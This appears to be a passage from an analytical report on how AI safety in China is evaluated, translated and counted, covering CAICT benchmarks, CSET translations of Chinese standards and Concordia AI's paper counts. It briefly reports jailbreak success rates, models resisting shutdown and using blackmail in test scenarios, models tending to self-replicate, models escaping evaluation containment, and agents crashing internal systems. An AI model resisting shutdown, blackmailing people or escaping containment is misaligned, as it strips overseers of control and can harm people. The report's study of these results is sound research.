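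Test settings also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI recommended. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4% in its own report and as 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

Two benchmarks can also disagree when they seem to measure the same thing. Concordia AI used two sets of harmful biology questions in its first report. On one, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, but on the other only 15% did. Whether a model is found to refuse most harmful biology questions could therefore depend on which set the evaluator chose.

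The choice of comparison models affects how bad a result looks. In an early test, the American technology company Cisco used an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful prompts, and it worked every time on DeepSeek's model. SecurityWeek contrasted this with a 26% success rate on OpenAI's o1, but the rates on the other models tested ranged from 36% to 96%. So although the test is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, it only weakly supports the claim that they were uniquely poor.

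### Tests inside China

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has run its own AI safety benchmark since 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI (2026), found the tests intriguing but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of the results. Outsiders therefore know that a state-affiliated tester rated two models as high-risk, but not which of the three companies made them.

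Anonymous results can also lack the numbers needed to interpret them. CAICT reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% of answers or from 20% to 60%. CAICT does sometimes name the model it tested. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. Chinese academics also name models when they publish failures. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping.

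In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, so counting the expansion as the start of frontier-risk testing in China could be premature. *AI Safety in China* said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. Early results for 2026 covered AI agents on personal devices. These agents produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

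Entry to the 2026 round is voluntary, and CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies. The round includes tests of coding models, AI smartphones and agents. Given its past practice, CAICT is more likely to name the companies that pass than those that fail. A company could also be missing from the published results because CAICT offered no test for its kind of product.

### Benchmarks that fade away

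Institutions usually announce the launch of a benchmark but have little reason to announce that they have stopped updating it, so launch announcements alone don't show which benchmarks are still maintained. In 2025, Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in an issue of ChinAI, which the *China x AI Reference list* gives as *Abandoned? Checking in on Three Key AI Safety Benchmarks*. He found CAICT's to be "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

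Ding also concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed over time, with much of the focus on hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. He corrected this in 2026 because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. AI Safety in China still describes the results that CAICT published in 2025 as narrower than its original plan, covering only hallucinations and coding. Ding's mistake shows how hard it is, even for a specialist who reads Chinese, to establish that a programme has shrunk or ended, because an observer would have to search everywhere to be sure that there were no new results.

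In July 2026, a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will evaluate models on six dimensions, including privacy protection and what the centre calls value alignment, and cover 31 risks in five categories. China's generative AI standard also lists 31 risks, so the benchmark may mainly test compliance with existing content rules. Anyone counting it as a safety test should check in a year whether the centre has published any results.

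### What a refusal rate can miss

A developer may have done safety work even if its model has a low refusal rate. It may have tested the model thoroughly and released it anyway, or put its effort into filters on its own website. CAISI warned that tests of Z.AI's hosted service could give different results from CAISI's own tests, especially for safeguards.

People also use hosted copies outside the developer's website. MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was handling nearly a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. A host could compress or retrain a model without telling its users, so a test of one copy may not apply to another. The paper also describes a monitor, built by Jonah Leshin and colleagues, that repeatedly samples a hosted model's answers to the same prompts to detect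 such changes.

The joint test of Kimi K3 raises the same problem in reverse. UK AISI and CAISI published it before Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the test, so the downloaded version is unlikely to refuse more. If the hosted model had refused everything, the result would have been a poor guide to how the downloaded version behaves.

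A high refusal rate can mislead as well, because Chinese developers must train their models to avoid politically sensitive content. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on political questions, its answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English (CAISI). An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship, and one who counted every refusal in Chinese as a safety measure would have mistaken censorship for safety work. Content rules might also explain part of GLM-5.2's mixed result, if Z.AI mainly trained it to recognise forbidden subjects and wording. CAISI's tests can't show whether it did.

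Evaluations can also fail to contain the models being tested, as happened in July and August 2026, when models from four developers, including Moonshot, reached the live internet (Last Week in AI, 2026).

Evaluators have interests too. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". His department had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Concordia AI's finding that American model families had the most consistently low risk is also hard to attribute to national bias.

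Political interests may affect when a government publishes test results more than they affect the scores. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI published an evaluation of R1 at the end of September. Until then, outsiders who found no American government results for R1 could have wrongly concluded that the government hadn't tested it.

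## Translation into English

Evaluators can test a Chinese model without reading Chinese, but most other evidence about AI safety in China reaches English readers only after someone translates it. A few small projects do much of this translation. They can't cover everything Chinese institutions publish, so their choice of texts affects both what English readers know about and how well they understand it.

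### Who translates and how they choose

Jeffrey Ding lets readers of his newsletter, ChinAI, vote on some of the texts he translates. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he reports that they voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT white paper, although he had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI". The vote is a good guide to what subscribers already find interesting, but an important subject that few of them have heard of could easily lose.

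CSET, the Georgetown research centre, uses professional translators and an in-house editor, who add notes on difficult words. It was still publishing translations of Chinese AI standards in May 2026. Most of its founding money came in 2019 from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that also funds research on AI risk.

Other projects specialise more. China Law Translate, founded by Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, covers laws and regulations, including drafts. Stanford's DigiChina translates and annotates documents on digital policy. Interpret: China, at the Washington think tank CSIS, translates speeches and essays by Chinese officials and scholars and adds commentary. The newsletters ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs mostly translate passages as part of their own analysis. Someone who relies only on China Law Translate or only on Interpret: China will therefore see mainly one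 kind of text. A project's website can stay online long after its translators have slowed down or stopped, so the date of its newest translation is a better sign of activity.

In 2019, Ding described a "language asymmetry" between Chinese and English readers. Chinese technology media translated and analysed big Western AI stories within a day or two, because many outlets were competing to do it. He didn't measure how much was translated into English, but he gave examples of what English readers could miss. One was an essay based on interviews with Tencent insiders, which described the company's user profiles as imprecise and its algorithm engineers as "pitifully few" while Western media ran headlines about Chinese companies outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Another was an argument by Zhou Zhihua, who leads an AI laboratory at Nanjing University, that researchers should stay away from strong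 AI even if it is possible. Anyone who believed in 2019 that Chinese scientists weren't discussing such risks may not have seen the discussion in English.

Chinese institutions still follow foreign news closely. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the white paper that ChinAI's readers voted for, came out in January 2026 and mentions an AI safety law that New York's governor signed the month before. CAICT slightly mistranslated the law's name, turning the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act into the Chinese for "Responsible AI and Safety Education Act", which suggests that the law is about safety education.

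### Official English versions

When a Chinese institution supplies its own English text, readers can use it without waiting for a translator, but they have to trust the institution's version. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has called Beijing's English translations "never right" and urged colleagues to use the Chinese originals (South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025)).

Bell (2022), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, found that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's translations vary in quality and may convey a different message from the Chinese original, usually by accident but perhaps sometimes on purpose. He recommended using professional translations where possible.

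*What is Lost in Translation* (Mokry, 2022) compares Chinese foreign policy statements with their official English translations. Mokry's accompanying dataset covers selected statements from 2013 to 2019 and sorts the discrepancies into minor differences, differences in degree and substantive differences. Rubio did not make this distinction in his remark. Counting all three together would exaggerate the problem, because many small departures from the Chinese are ordinary good translation. Since the dataset covers only foreign policy statements up to 2019, it can't show how often official translations of AI documents mislead, but its categories are useful for judging individual cases.

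CnAISDA, the state-backed AI safety network, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English (Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" (Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site). The English name puts safety before development, reversing the Chinese order.

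Neither the Chinese name nor the English one is strong evidence of whether the organisation puts safety first. The Chinese name follows a set phrase, "development and security", which Chinese officials routinely use in that order. The English name contains the words "AI Safety", which foreigners know from the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up. The founders may have chosen each name because it would sound familiar to its audience.

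In Mokry's terms, the reversed order is probably a difference in degree, since both names contain both words. The change from "research network" to "association" is arguably more substantive. An association sounds like a single body with members and staff, while a research network could be a loose arrangement between institutions that keep their own staff and budgets. A foreign government looking for a Chinese partner would want to know which one it was dealing with.

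The two names also make CnAISDA harder to find in translated documents. CAICT's January 2026 white paper uses the Chinese name when it describes an event CnAISDA held in Shanghai, so searching a literal translation of the paper for "CnAISDA" or "AI Safety and Development Association" would find nothing.

Sometimes an official translator avoids choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both. In July 2025, CAICT and several partners released an expanded version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, adding international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* once, but Secrss reproduces an official English title with "Security and Safety". Using both words is a reasonable way to translate an ambiguous one, but an English reader could take it as evidence that the drafters had distinguished the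 two ideas and decided to cover both, which the Chinese title doesn't show.

Misreadings of this kind can reach government policy. CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that one translation of a Chinese phrase from 2013 critically affected the conclusions of a 2020 paper by the US State Department's policy planning staff. It recommends that governments routinely consult several experts on key terms.

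### Terms with more than one translation

The term 通用人工智能 can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. It can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes any chatbot that can both write code and summarise a letter.

The Politburo used the term in April 2023, when the official account of a meeting mainly about the economy called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, creating an environment that encourages innovation, and guarding against risks. If the leaders meant AGI, they were endorsing the pursuit of human-level AI, and the risks they had in mind could have included loss of control. If they meant general-purpose AI, they were probably responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, and may have been thinking mostly about harmful content and lost jobs. A translator has to pick one meaning,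 and a reader who sees only "AGI" can't tell that the Chinese term is ambiguous.

The context favours "general-purpose AI" as the translation, at least slightly. A month later, Beijing's city government used the same term in the title of a set of support measures that dealt largely with computing power, training data and large models. Companies needed these to build chatbots in 2023, though they would also need them to pursue AGI.

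Chinese also has a less ambiguous term for general-purpose AI, 通用目的人工智能, which adds the word for "purpose". CAICT's January 2026 white paper uses it when describing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is only weak evidence that the Politburo's drafters meant AGI when they left the word out, because CAICT was translating a European legal term nearly three years after the Politburo meeting.

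Loss of control (失控) has a standard English translation but no settled Chinese definition. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of it in the Chinese literature on AI. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control. The researchers distinguish two sides of the term: a system can fail to follow set rules or human wishes, or people can lose the ability to operate and manage it. The usual English translation keeps this ambiguity, which also affects the phrase "operational loss of control" in the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents.

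### Drafts that outlive the final text

An accurate translation can still mislead if the Chinese text has since changed. CSET has translated four versions of China's safety requirements for generative AI services, and one of them contains a warning about frontier risk that someone who reads only the other three could miss.

| Version | Chinese text online | CSET's translation | Delay | Frontier-risk warning in the general chapter |
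|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 document, draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 28 days | No |
| TC260 document, final | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 days | Yes |
| National standard, draft | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 days | No |
| National standard, final | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 332 days | No such chapter |

In the general provisions of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also tells them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The same chapter of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) has no such passage. Someone who read only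 the draft could reasonably have reported that China's safety requirements for chatbots ignored frontier risk, but that report would have been out of date within five months.

Someone who read only the February 2024 document could make the opposite mistake. TC260 turned it into a national standard, and the overview chapter of the draft, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), no longer has the warning. The final version, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has no such chapter, and its introduction doesn't mention these risks. The drafters could have moved the subject elsewhere, for example into the 25-page appendix on assessing a service, so the appendix needs to be checked before claiming that they dropped it.

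The warning was never a strong requirement. TC260 told providers to pay attention to these risks, but the document's chapter on safety assessment covers training data, generated content and refusals to answer, not whether a model can deceive people or copy itself. The drafters may have removed the passage from the national standard because nobody could check compliance with it, or because they were saving the subject for the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published four months after the draft standard. The texts don't show which explanation, if either, is right.

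Readers who stopped at CSET's introduction to its February 2024 translation would not have learned of the warning about biological weapons and self-replication. The introduction, on the first page, describes one notable addition since the draft, a requirement to assess the security of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. That was a sensible choice for readers interested in the chip trade.

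The final national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, almost seven months before CSET published its translation. Until then, people who relied on CSET had only the draft. According to CSET, the final text has much more detail on practices such as not training on personal information or copyrighted works without permission. CSET also questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

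CSET added a notice to its web page for the 2023 draft saying that a final version exists, but the opening pages of the PDF have no such notice, so someone who gets the PDF from a colleague could easily take it for the current rule. The policy database AGORA also hosts copies of CSET's translations, with a warning that they may leave out the translators' notes. CSET uses those notes to explain, for instance, that the Chinese authors called the document "security requirements" in English and that CSET preferred "safety".

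Translated titles can vary too. CSET translated the draft of a related standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* when it had found no public copy of the final text. Its 2026 translation of the main standard uses "Security Specifications" for what appears to be the same document, so a search for one title could miss the other.

Chinese readers have similar trouble with foreign documents. CAICT's January 2026 white paper says the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers four areas of risk, including "lobbyist ability". This must be persuasion, which OpenAI tracked as a category in the first version but removed as a tracked category from the second, in April 2025.

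### Two accounts of one CAICT report

In November 2025, two months before the white paper, CAICT published another report on AI safety. Two English newsletters covered it, so readers can compare what each chose to report. ChinAI's issue on this report is easy to confuse with its issue on the white paper, because the English titles of the two reports differ by one word and both are labeled 2025. Issue 343 covers the January white paper, which ChinAI calls the "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report", and issue 351 covers the November "AI Safety/Security Research Report".

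Issue 351 of ChinAI and issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter very probably describe the same report. Both date it to November 2025 and give the same risk ratings for 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. But ChinAI mentions a 40-page PDF while Concordia AI counts 58 pages, so they may have used different editions.

| Subject | ChinAI's takeaways | Concordia AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
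| Risk ratings of 15 coding models | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed results | For the two high-risk models | For the models as a group |
| Most results are anonymous | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Faults in DeepSeek R1's reasoning | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Priority given to loss of control | Not mentioned | Medium to low |
| No discussion of biological or nuclear risks | Not mentioned | Yes |

Ding concentrated on tests with striking results, such as the question that made DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. He said he had gone through only half of the report, and his issue links to a full translation. Concordia AI, which specialises in frontier risk, looked for what CAICT had said about that subject and noticed what it had left out. Readers of ChinAI's takeaways would come away thinking about faulty models, while Concordia AI's summary would suggest to them that CAICT doesn't yet treat loss of control as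 urgent.

According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT sets priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It rated the severity of loss of control as very high, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority, despite their lower severity, because they are likely to happen. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Quoting only "medium-to-low priority" could give the false impression that CAICT doesn't think loss of control would be very harmful.

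Concordia AI also reported the more worrying test results. People without expertise got working attack code from the coding models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. Foreign observers often point out this difference, and it is useful to have a Chinese tester confirm it.

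The November report is still an incomplete guide to CAICT's views. Concordia AI was surprised that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance. The January white paper does mention AI's use in biological and chemical weapons, but only as a risk whose probability is hard to calculate. It also describes foreign experiments in some detail. In one, OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests despite being told to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of a test scenario.

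None of this appears in Ding's takeaways from the white paper. He did quote the phrase "value alignment lapses" from a passage on "unknown risks", but in CAICT's full text the same sentence goes on to mention "even loss of control of the technology" (甚至是技术失控). His English readers did not see this stronger warning, which may have been missing from the slide version he was working from.

His takeaways also leave out CAICT's update on the 2024 safety commitments. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them, and in July 2025, 18 companies had published accounts of what they were doing to carry them out. These accounts are self-reported and no substitute for an audit, but they would be useful to anyone checking on the commitments.

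### What machine translation changes

Anyone can now paste a Chinese standard into a chatbot and get readable English within minutes. For someone who already has the document, this removes most of the delay in the table above. Between November 2025 and May 2026, for example, a reader could have translated the final standard from TC260's website instead of relying on CSET's translation of the old draft.

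Machine translation helps much less with finding documents. In the imaginary year of 100 safety measures described earlier, outsiders discovered 16 public-facing measures and 3 internal ones, and translators covered 14 of the 19. If machines translated all 19 and compilers included the same proportions as before, readers would see about 13 or 14 measures instead of 10, but about 89% of them would still be public-facing, compared with 90% before.

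Fluent machine translation can also hide problems that a good human translator points out. Chinese standards use 应 for requirements and 宜 for recommendations. CSET's translation of the 2024 draft standard uses "shall" and "should" for these, with the Chinese words in brackets. In everyday Chinese, 应 often means "should", so a machine that followed that usage would turn a requirement into advice. CSET also explains that 境外, which it translates as "foreign", covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. A machine could use the same word without the explanation, and a reader would then misunderstand which training data the rules on foreign sources apply to.

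A specialist may also notice errors in the Chinese source that a faithful machine translation would reproduce. CAICT's slides, for example, described a game of Chinese chess between DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but Ding thought the two had played ordinary chess.

Whether machine translation is good enough for this work depends on which errors it makes, as well as its general accuracy. A system that translated 99% of sentences correctly would still mistranslate an average of three in a 300-sentence standard. Clumsy descriptions of data formats would hardly matter, but turning requirements into recommendations could change a reader's view of how strict the standard is.

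A better test would count how often a system keeps the difference between 应 and 宜, and how often it warns the reader that a term such as 通用人工智能 has two meanings. CSET's translations could serve as the answer key. But those translations may be in the systems' training data, so the test should also include recent documents not yet published in English.

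## Concordia AI's reports and the counting of safety papers

Concordia AI counted about six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in mid-2023. By mid-2026 its database showed 50 to 60 a month. Chinese researchers are clearly writing more on the subject, but the size of the increase depends on what Concordia AI counts as a safety paper, and another count gives a very different result.

Besides testing models, Concordia AI compiles much of what English readers learn about AI safety in China. It finds Chinese documents and papers, summarises them in English and adds its own interpretation. A mistake or bias in this work could therefore reach many readers.

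### The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI published its first State of AI Safety in China report in October 2023, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chinese standards at the time dealt mostly with security and robustness. However, a 2023 document from China's top AI standards body had mentioned alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

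The second edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is a set of 107 slides on technical research, Chinese and international governance, company practices, and expert and public opinion. It covers only risks from the most capable general models and from specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers would call AI security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

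This avoids counting every document that contains the word *anquan*. But the reports then collect the part of Chinese activity that most interests people worried about frontier risk, and a reader could easily overestimate how large that part is. The 2024 edition does give some sense of proportion by reporting that several influential industry associations had started safety projects, mainly on content and data security.

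| Edition | Published | Main period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October 2023 | Developments up to publication |
| Spring 2024 | 14 May 2024 | October 2023 to spring 2024 |
| 2025 | July 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| 2026 | 14 July 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 |

The 2025 edition covers fourteen months and the 2026 edition covers twelve, so a count of developments would probably be lower for the 2026 edition even if the pace had stayed the same.

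The companion website to the 2026 edition lets readers explore Concordia AI's database of papers and research groups. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China that July, used it as his source for the figure of 50 to 60 papers a month in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). He found close Chinese counterparts to Western research on models that copy themselves, deceive people or behave differently when they recognise a test. He also saw more work on interpretability, which the 2024 edition had described as scarce. Labenz chose these papers to show how similar the two research communities are, so they don't show what a typical Chinese safety paper is like.

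### One newsletter entry

Concordia AI's newsletter covers developments between the reports, and most of its policy entries have the same three parts. A good example is the entry in *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) on TC260's September 2025 guidelines for responding to AI emergencies.

The "Background" part gives the date, the issuing body and the kind of document, and "Content" summarises the text. In the document, TC260 distinguished three kinds of incident (harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks) and four levels of severity, from general to "especially major". It also described how companies should prepare response teams, watch for problems, suspend a service if necessary and report to regulators. "Implications" gives Concordia AI's own judgement of what the document means.

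Concordia AI links to its sources, so readers can check the first two parts against the originals. For instance, its *Special Edition* (2025), on that year's World AI Conference, links to the Chinese and English texts of a global action plan on AI governance.

The "Implications" part needs more care because it can include predictions. In the emergency entry, Concordia AI notes that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse. It adds, however, that the guidelines will build capacity that "could be applied to frontier risks in the future". That prediction is reasonable, since a company with a trained response team would presumably cope better with any kind of emergency. But someone looking for existing measures against frontier risk would find very little in these guidelines.

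Concordia AI doesn't claim to cover everything. It calls the papers in issue 23 "just a subset" of the interesting ones, and the issue gives no rule for choosing them. The number of entries per month also depends partly on how busy Concordia AI's staff are. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late because of the group's work on the AI summit in France, and covered three months at once. In the autumn of 2026, AI Safety in China published four briefs in seven weeks.

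Sometimes every English-language monitor misses an event. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution later searched for coverage in English and Chinese and found only the university's own announcement, in Chinese.

### How Concordia AI counts papers

Concordia AI builds its database from preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution". Applying that test requires some judgement, because safety researchers often work across borders. One paper in issue 23, about AI models that design proteins, had authors from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton. The 2024 list of key Chinese research groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers in the United States. A count of American papers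 could reasonably include the protein paper and work from both groups.

Concordia AI then keeps only papers on frontier models, mainly large general models and AI models for science. It acknowledges that this leaves out many safety papers on smaller models. It says this partly explains why it counts few interpretability papers, since much interpretability research uses small models.

The restriction probably makes growth look faster than it was. For example, the 2024 edition features a paper in which researchers from Tsinghua and the company RealAI tested image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. If they had tried the same attacks on a small image classifier, the paper wouldn't have qualified. So when a group that already studies such attacks moves to larger models, its papers start to count, even if it publishes no more than before.

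The count also depends on where Concordia AI looks, and preprints seem to be an important source. Issue 23 lists eight further papers without summarising them and labels seven as preprints on arXiv. Researchers use this website to post papers, usually in English, before peer review. A count that relied on such websites would miss most articles in Chinese-language journals.

Concordia AI identifies key research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, because the senior researchers who guide the work are usually listed last. In 2024 a group qualified if at least one such person had three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with thirteen on the October 2023 list, which had a much lower threshold. Concordia AI dropped five groups, merged two and added four.

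Someone who compared only the totals would think the field had shrunk, although the number of papers had more than doubled. A later rise in the number of groups could wrongly suggest that new people had entered the field, because more groups will qualify if researchers publish more papers each and the threshold stays at three.

### The count over time

| Approximate period | Papers a month | Basis |
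|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 2024 report |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | 2024 report |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 | Calculated from the database total |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Companion website, as Labenz read it |

The figure of 30 comes from a total in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), which put the database at over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The rates in the 2024 report account for about 132 of them (7 × 6 + 6 × 15). That leaves about 570 papers for the remaining 19 months, or 30 a month. If Concordia AI later added older papers that it had missed, the real average for those months would be lower.

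The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point. The podcast notes report a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month in 2023". The rise is eight- to tenfold from Concordia AI's average of six a month, and three- to fourfold from the winter of 2023–24. All of these are large increases, but readers who see only "more than tenfold" might not realise that most of the multiplication happened from a very small base.

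A growing Chinese total doesn't show how China compares with other countries either. Labenz roughly estimated that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. If China publishes 55 a month and "a few hundred" means 300, China's share of the combined total could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, which is too wide a range to tell which side publishes more.

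### Georgetown's count and the choice of base

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown's CSET, compares countries directly. It used software to pick out AI safety research from a large collection of scholarly articles. In 2024 it estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, of which about 12% had Chinese authors and 40% had American ones.

Twelve per cent of the Observatory's 30,000 articles is 3,600, or 50 a month over six years. Concordia AI counted six a month in 2023, just after the Observatory's period ended. Joining the two series would make it look as if Chinese safety research collapsed in 2023 and took three years to recover.

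The more likely explanation is that the Observatory used a much broader definition. It counted research on models of any size, including work on fairness and on explaining ordinary machine-learning systems. Concordia AI's count is more useful for studying frontier risk, while the Observatory's is more useful for comparing countries because the Observatory applied the same definition to all of them.

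Even with one set of papers, the percentage reported for China depends on the denominator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers worldwide publish 5,000 AI safety papers in a year, including 600 from China, and that Chinese researchers publish 40,000 AI papers of all kinds. China then produces 12% of the world's AI safety papers, while safety papers make up 1.5% of China's AI papers.

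| What the count includes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of all safety papers | 600 of 5,000 | 12% |
| Safety's share of China's AI papers | 600 of 40,000 | 1.5% |
| China's share after adding 200 papers from Chinese-language journals | 800 of 5,200 | 15% |
| China's share of safety papers on frontier models only | 150 of 600 | 25% |

The 12% figure is China's share of the world's AI safety research, while 1.5% is the fraction of China's AI research that concerns safety. A country with a huge AI sector can produce a large share of the world's safety papers even if very few of its AI researchers work on safety. Newspapers could accurately report either figure as "China's share of AI safety research", or 25% if they considered only frontier models.

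The missing journals probably matter less for technical research than the example suggests. Chinese computer scientists have strong career reasons to publish in English at international conferences, so most of their important safety papers should be visible abroad. Legal scholars and policy researchers write more for Chinese readers, so a count that included their work would miss much more without Chinese journals.

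### What a paper count leaves out

A count gives every paper the same weight. Issue 23 summarises a study in which Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 models situations where they might try to copy themselves, and over half showed a tendency to do so without control. Other papers in the same count propose a small improvement to an existing training method.

Concordia AI tried to assess quality by looking at senior researchers' honours. In 2024, eight of the eleven key groups had someone with a best-paper award or nomination from a leading conference, or a place among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good, but a researcher could have earned either honour for work on an unrelated subject. It calls the measures "incomplete and lagging" and encourages readers to look at the papers themselves.

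The papers are also unevenly spread among institutions. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database. Unlike most university groups, the laboratory also develops its own models, so some of its safety researchers may have influence over a product.

Counts of papers leave out research that never becomes a paper. At an event connected with the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a presentation on confining dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, so that a developer could switch those parts off. The Cognitive Revolution searched in English and Chinese for a paper on it and found none.

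The largest gap in paper counts is whether the research affects company products. A paper can influence a product without leaving any public trace, or have no effect on it. The number of safety papers rose severalfold after 2023, but SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases.

Reading company papers can reveal more than counting them. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for incidents that Chinese laboratories had admitted in their technical papers. He found agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging another organisation's systems. There may have been no such incidents, but Colville notes that companies have no duty to disclose serious ones to the public.

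He also found that Z.AI had removed from its website a public list of software flaws discovered by GLM-5.3. The company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Outsiders lost a source of evidence about the model without any change in the count of Chinese safety papers.

### Concordia AI as a participant

Concordia AI takes part in much of the activity it reports on. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, and Tse advises the conference's organisers. He is also an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. The alliance works with CAICT on evaluations and on the companies' safety commitments.

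The spring 2026 issue of the newsletter has an entry on a 90-page TC260 report about the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI interpreted as a sign that Chinese governance of agents was becoming more systematic. At the end of the issue, under its own recent work, Concordia AI announced that it had joined TC260's new working group on AI safety. Readers who stopped after the entry would not have known that Concordia AI belonged to a group within the organisation whose work it was assessing.

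In 2025 Concordia AI disclosed a similar connection more clearly. Its conference issue described Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing frontier risks and named Concordia AI as a co-author. It then cited the framework as evidence that the laboratory was putting its safety ideas into practice. The framework may well be good evidence of that, but Concordia AI was partly assessing its own work. The issue also covered the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that Tse had signed.

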